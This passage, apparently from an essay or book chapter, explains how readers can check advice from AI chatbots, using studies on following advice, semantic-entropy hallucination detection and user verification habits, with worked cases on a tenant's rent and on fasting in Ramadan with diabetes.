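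People who read the neutral summary moved about 7 points towards the selfish option on the study's scale, while those who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from it. The good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than the summary, so Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow the recommendation itself as long as the advice "seems good enough".

The conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The summary repeated that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason to sell to him, so these participants did see a reason. The published averages also imply that the good reasons moved people by about 10 points. The gap between 10 and 7 could be chance, or it could be a real effect too small for the experiment to detect. The backfiring shows that people paid at least some attention to what the chatbot wrote.

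In another of the experiments, participants trusted a chatbot much less after it gave them irrelevant advice, but its next recommendation influenced them about as much as one from a chatbot that had answered sensibly.

### What could count as evidence of wise advice

A reader can judge from the answer itself whether it fits the particular case. If the reply to the tired woman would suit a student before his exams equally well, it hasn't used what she wrote. Her details have to affect the recommendation, so repeating them isn't enough. A reply that takes account of her broken nights would probably start with who else could get up for her father, and leave out the gratitude journal.

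Questions are a good sign for the same reason. An adviser who asks whether she has brothers or sisters is collecting information he needs. But a chatbot can ask three questions and then send the list it would have sent anyway, so questions are a good sign only if different answers would lead to different advice.

An answer should be specific about its limits. "I can't tell from this whether your father is safe alone at night, and his doctor could assess that" tells the woman what is uncertain and how to find out. "Consult a professional" could be added to any answer, and mostly protects the adviser.

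Outcomes over time are the strongest evidence of whether advice is good, and researchers have only begun to collect it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those with the most severe problems.

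The advice was mostly safe. A filter blocked harmful replies before anyone saw them, and after reviewing the blocked replies, the researchers judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages might have contained harmful advice. But in the long run, people who received advice were no better off than people who chatted about their hobbies.

This result is discouraging for such a widely used tool, but the trial has limits. Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether that was better than no conversation. It tested only one conversation, with a model that is now old. In the control group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so "following" may sometimes have meant very little.

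General well-being is also an imprecise measure of wisdom. Good advice may make someone unhappier for a while, for example by leading her to admit that she can no longer look after her father at home. A fairer test would be to ask people beforehand what they hope to achieve, then check months later whether they achieved it and still think it was worth wanting. Researchers would need to follow many people, since one good outcome could be luck.

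The trial contains one encouraging sign that fitting advice to the person helps. Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. They followed its advice slightly more often than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them (77.7% against 73.6%) and, according to Luettgau and colleagues, reported higher well-being at the follow-up.

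## Ways of checking an answer and what each can show

A reader has to check an answer without waiting months to see how the advice turns out. Most answers mix several kinds of statement, so no single check works for every statement.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Suppose a tenant in England has had no heating for three weeks and asks a chatbot whether she can stop paying rent. The chatbot replies with four statements, each of which needs a different check:

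| Kind of statement | In the reply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The law makes landlords keep heating in repair | Look it up in the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985 |
| Inference | Her landlord has therefore broken the law | Ask what else would have to be true |
| Interpretation | Three weeks is longer than the "reasonable time" he has for repairs | Find out how courts and housing advisers read the phrase |
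| Advice | She should withhold the rent until he acts | Ask what could happen to her if she does |

The fact is correct. The inference has a gap, because a landlord generally has to know about a fault inside the home before he is to blame for not repairing it, and the AI doesn't ask whether she told him. The interpretation is arguable, so she can't look it up as she would a date, but an adviser will know what courts usually accept. The advice is dangerous, because tenants who stop paying rent can lose their homes even when the landlord is in the wrong.

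If she looked up only the Act, she would find the first statement confirmed and might well trust the rest. Checking each statement separately guards against this but doesn't reveal what the answer left out. For example, every reason for walking to the car wash would have passed this check. She should also ask what a good answer would have to mention that this one doesn't.

### Opening the source and leaving the page

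If an answer cites a source, the reader can find the passage and compare it with the claim. He should also read the surrounding sentences and check the date. Searching for a source is enough to expose an invented one, but he has to read a real source to discover that the chatbot has misdescribed it, as chatbots did in many of the faulty court filings.

Opening the source doesn't guarantee a right answer. In Kim's experiment, most people who opened a link beside a wrong answer still got the question wrong. The source may also be mistaken, and then comparing the answer with it carefully shows only that the chatbot copied the mistake accurately. So the reader also needs to know whether the source is reliable.

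Studying a source's own pages is a natural but poor way to judge whether it is reliable. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers then at Stanford University, watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away from it over adoption by gay couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did.

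The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and examined its layout, references and description of itself. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new browser tabs and searched for what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. It works because an organisation controls its own site but has much less control over what newspapers, critics and encyclopedias write about it.

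A chatbot's answer has no author whose reputation readers can look up, so they have to apply lateral reading to the sources it cites or, if it cites none, to the claim itself. They can search for the claim in neutral words and see whether unconnected organisations report it. The method fails when the sites they find have copied one another, or when they read only the search engine's AI summary, which comes from another language model. It also helps little with obscure sources that nobody has written about, and even a source with a good reputation can be wrong about a particular claim.

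The study was small, and its participants judged websites rather than chatbot answers. But the difference between the groups was large, and there is little reason to think that studying a polished page would work better when an AI wrote it.

### Asking again and semantic entropy

When a claim has no source, the reader can ask the same question in the same words in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. The conversation should be new because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model tends to be more confident in its earlier answer when that answer is in the conversation. The reader should also turn off any memory the assistant carries from one chat to the next.

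Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of check into a measurement. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model may answer differently next time. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different one, KRAS G12D.

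The researchers put each question to a model ten times. They then sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning, using another language model to judge whether each of two answers implied the other. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go into one group, although the words differ. Finally they calculated the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

SE = −Σ p_c × ln p_c

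where p_c is the share of the answers in group c. This is the simple version, which needs only the answers, and *HalluScan* (2026) writes it in the same form. The full version also uses the probabilities that the model gave to the words, but Farquhar and colleagues found that counting worked about as well.

Suppose that seven of ten answers name G12C in various wordings, two name G12D and one names some other protein. Then

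SE = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had meant the same, and ln 10 (about 2.30) if all ten had differed in meaning. A score of 0.80 corresponds to about 2.2 equally common answers, so this model's answers are inconsistent but not random.

The score is not a probability of error, and it doesn't show which group is right. It would still be 0.80 if the seven answers were wrong and the two were right. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, some answers said a television service launched in 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

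Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google queries and simple mathematics. Its AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning. The models were small or are now old, and the researchers withheld the passages that accompanied some questions so that the models would make more mistakes.

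For longer texts, researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, asked each question three times and compared the new answers with the claim. Readers can do this by hand by asking a specific question, such as "Where did she study?", several times and grouping the answers by eye. Asking for the whole biography again is less useful because the new version may cover different parts of the person's life.

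### Errors that repeat

Suppose a chatbot recommends walking to the car wash ten times out of ten. All the answers fall into one group, so p = 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, and they say it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or reasons badly in a systematic way.

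Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors in four models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. On such errors, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing and sometimes worse. On errors that varied, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92.

Part of that contrast follows from the definition, because the researchers tested a method that looks for variation on errors selected for having almost none. Their finding about how common such errors are is more informative. They compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. If the same is true of current assistants, a growing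 share of their remaining errors will recur when the question is asked again. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which looks for signs of instability while a model reasons, also reports that a "non-trivial fraction" of errors were stable.

Agreement among a chatbot's repeated answers is weaker evidence when its wrong answers also tend to agree. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and its repeated answers all agree in 80% of the cases where it is right. If they also all agree in 10% of the cases where it is wrong, agreement should raise the reader's confidence from 90% to almost 99%. If they all agree in half of the cases where it is wrong, agreement should raise confidence only to about 94%. In that second case, disagreement would lower confidence to 78%, so an answer that changes when the question is repeated needs another check but may well be right.

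Researchers still use semantic entropy as a standard of comparison, but in 2026 it no longer looks like the best method. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 ways of detecting hallucinations on 17 sets of tasks. The table shows the average AUC on question answering for five of them:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
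| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Looking for contradictions between repeated answers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the original paper, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues drew five answers per question instead of ten, and their average includes multiple-choice questions and questions that came with a passage. They conclude that comparing repeated answers is generally more informative than asking a model how confident it is. This is clearly true of Llama 3.2 3B, the model they use as an illustration, but on question answering with Qwen3 14B, stated confidence did slightly better than either of the answer-comparison methods above.

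Another drawback of semantic entropy is the extra computation it takes, because it "always requires sampling multiple answers" (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes successors that need less computation because they estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer. In Li's tests, these methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on question answering. Developers could build them into their products, but a chat user can't see the model's internal activity and can only ask again. The results above come from small open-weight models, so they don't show how well asking again works with the user's own assistant.

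### Changing the model, the speaker or the subject

Asking the same model again may not reveal an error it makes repeatedly, so a reader can ask a different model instead. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. All four assistants failed the car wash question in the same way. But Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. If a second model repeated a tenth of the first one's errors and nine-tenths of its right answers, its agreement would multiply the odds that the first answer was right by nine.

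The two findings probably differ because they come from different kinds of questions. Models may misremember different obscure facts, but the car wash error seems to come from an association they have all learned. The 9.6% figure also leaves out questions on which Llama made the same mistake only some of the time, and it comes from one pair of older models.

Tan and colleagues also trained detectors to find errors in one model's answer using a second model's internal activity as it processed that answer. A large second model from a different family helped most. This suggests choosing a second assistant from a different company and checking that it runs on a different model, because many specialised chatbots use one of the well-known ones. The second assistant should get the original question without the first answer, which might influence its reply.

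To check a chatbot's verdict on a quarrel, the reader can open a new conversation, describe the dispute in the first person as the other person would, and ask the same question. If the chatbot now sides with the other person, its first verdict depended on who was telling the story and deserves no weight. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes failed this check in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

A man who tests a chatbot's verdict on a dispute by giving it the other person's side has to write that side himself. If he thinks his sister is selfish, he may write an account in which she effectively admits it, and the chatbot will then find against her twice. It would help to include the facts she would mention and he would rather leave out, or to ask someone who likes her to read his version. Even if the verdict stays the same, it is still based only on what he knows.

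A reader can also try the chatbot on a subject he knows well. A beekeeper who asks it ten questions about bees will see how many it gets wrong and, more usefully, what its fluent mistakes look like. But the result may not carry over to other subjects. A chatbot may do well on beekeeping, which many books and forums cover, and badly on the parking rules of a small town. The test is most informative if the questions are about as obscure as the one he needs answered. Ten right answers are also too few to rule out a fairly high error rate.

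### Asking someone who is answerable

For advice with serious consequences, readers can take the chatbot's answer to someone who is accountable for the advice they give, such as a doctor, a solicitor or a member of the clergy. It helps to bring the original question and details of one's circumstances along with the answer, and to ask what that person would want to know before giving advice.

A clinician can examine a patient, ask about things he didn't think to mention and see him again if the advice doesn't work. A careless clinician may also lose her licence, job or reputation, which gives her a reason to admit when a question is beyond her. A chatbot has no such reason, and its maker's terms of use typically limit the company's liability.

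People who are accountable for their advice still make mistakes, and they can be rushed, biased or out of date. They also charge fees or have waiting lists, which is often why someone asked a chatbot instead. A professional may also be passing on a chatbot's work, as the lawyer in Louisiana did, so it is fair to ask an adviser whether she has checked the point herself.

### Whether people check

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of users said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. The 38% figure is probably too high, because some of those users also admitted relying uncritically on summaries. In an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in the same paper, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

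How people choose what to check is just as important. One of Ryser's participants verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another followed "my gut instinct". Relying on such impressions catches clumsy errors but misses those that are fluently written. A third participant had a better rule. He checked more when a mistake would matter more and when he knew less about the subject.

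*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to make checking easier. The tool splits a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims, then shows which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used it to edit a 300-word draft, written by a language model, about four papers on Mars exploration. They also edited another model-written draft using ordinary links to passages in the papers.

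With PaperTrail, the researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text. On a measure where 1 means no changes, they scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. More than half mentioned lack of time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One participant said they had not read any of the papers and "figured it was close enough".

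The lack of edits doesn't prove that people ignored the warnings, because the researchers counted changed words, not corrected errors. Someone who checked every claim and found no errors would look the same as someone who checked nothing. Participants also had no personal stake in the drafts and rated the tool as harder to use than the ordinary links. The study does show that making people more suspicious isn't enough to make them rewrite a text when they are short of time.

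Showing more detail about a model's uncertainty can even reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were correct. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the less certain words.

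People who saw the diagram opened links 32% of the time and searched the web 25% of the time, compared with 56% and 34% for people given no uncertainty information. Shading words didn't significantly change how often people checked, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed to let people judge the answer without going elsewhere. If so, they were relying on poor evidence, because the diagram's scores came from the model's self-reported confidence.

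The size of the drop in checking is unclear because the paper also reports that the diagram group opened links 12% of the time when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, and these can't average 32%. The diagram differed from the other displays in both layout and detail, so either could have caused the drop. Less checking didn't lead to noticeably worse answers, as all four groups got between 62% and 66% right. Perhaps a quick search doesn't settle questions this hard. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong.

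Those participants knew they were in a study and had a search panel in front of them. Anthropic (2026), in a report called the AI Fluency Index, looked at ordinary use of its assistant, Claude. The company analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and recorded whether users did things such as checking facts. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, a program or some other finished piece of work. Users gave more instructions in these conversations but questioned the result less:

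| What users did | Change when Claude produced finished work |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked the model to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

One explanation is that people treat work that looks finished as finished. Anthropic also offers two less worrying explanations. Accuracy may matter less in such tasks (a page layout, say), and users may test the work outside the chat, for example by running the program. The data can't show which explanation is right, so they support the idea that polish discourages questions but don't establish it.

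Anthropic also found that users who built on earlier replies, instead of accepting the first one, were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. The company recommends staying in the conversation and pushing back. But questioning a reply is a way of building on it, so the two would be correlated even if long conversations didn't improve people's judgement. Pushing back may also make a model give up a correct answer. Follow-up questions can show what an answer assumes, but a new conversation or a check outside the chatbot is a better test of whether it is true.

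### A worked case: fasting with diabetes

Suppose a man of 58 with type 2 diabetes asks an Islamic chatbot whether he should fast in Ramadan, when Muslims neither eat nor drink from dawn to sunset. He takes metformin and gliclazide, but tells the chatbot only that he has diabetes and takes tablets. The chatbot replies that people whose diabetes is under control with tablets can fast safely. It quotes Quran 2:185, which allows those who are ill or travelling to fast on other days instead, but says this excuses only people too ill to leave their beds, so he must fast. It advises him to take all his tablets before dawn and trust in God.

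He can check the medical claim against the guidelines on diabetes and Ramadan from the International Diabetes Federation and the DAR International Alliance, a group of specialists in the subject. The chatbot's claim is false as a general statement. Under the guidelines, doctors score each patient's risk from many factors, including the treatment, past episodes of low blood sugar, kidney health and how earlier fasts went, rather than treating everyone who takes tablets alike. Metformin on its own rarely causes low blood sugar, but gliclazide can, because it makes the body release insulin even when the person hasn't eaten.

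The guidelines also advise anyone with diabetes who fasts to measure their blood sugar during the day and to break the fast at once if it falls below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), if it rises above 300 mg/dL (16.7 mmol/L), or if they feel ill. The reply left this out, so someone who checked only the statements in the reply would not have learned it.

He can easily check the verse in a Quran or a recognised translation, where he finds that the quotation is accurate. But he should also read the lines around it. The chatbot left out a later part of the same verse, which says that God wants ease for people and not hardship. The verse before it mentions feeding a poor person in place of fasting.

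Checking the interpretation takes a different kind of source, because the verse doesn't specify how ill a person must be. He can read laterally, by looking up who runs the chatbot and then what recognised jurists have written on the question. The main schools of Islamic law generally excuse a sick person, bedridden or not, if fasting is likely to make the illness worse, delay recovery or cause serious hardship. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many Muslim countries, ruled in 2009 that diabetic patients whom doctors place at high risk of serious harm should not fast. The chatbot's reading is therefore much stricter than the usual one, and the chatbot named nobody who holds it.

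"So you must fast" is an inference from the medical claim and the interpretation. Neither holds up, so the conclusion is unsupported, though it could still be right for him if his own risk is low.

Some of the other methods would have helped him less. If he had asked the question ten times, he might have got the same strict reading each time, with an entropy of 0. A second Islamic chatbot might run on the same underlying model. If he knows the Quran well, he could have tested the chatbot on verses and found it excellent, but that would not have shown whether it was reliable on gliclazide.

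The advice to take all the tablets before dawn is the most dangerous part, because a full dose of gliclazide followed by a day without food could make him collapse. He can't fix it by looking up a better timetable, because the right dose depends on his blood tests, kidneys, working day and whether he has had low blood sugar without noticing it. His doctor may change the dose, replace the drug with a safer one or advise him not to fast. The guidelines recommend discussing this six to eight weeks before Ramadan, which begins around 8 February in 2027, so he should see the doctor in December.

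The doctor can estimate how dangerous fasting would be for the man but has no authority to tell him what he owes God if he doesn't fast. For that he needs a scholar he trusts, who can ask which school of law he follows, how he has managed in other years, and whether he wants to fast out of devotion or because he is ashamed to be seen eating. The scholar in turn needs the doctor to judge whether the man could fast safely at another time of year, perhaps on the short days of December. If he could, most jurists would have him make up the days he missed. If he will never be able to fast safely, they would generally have him feed a poor person for each day instead.
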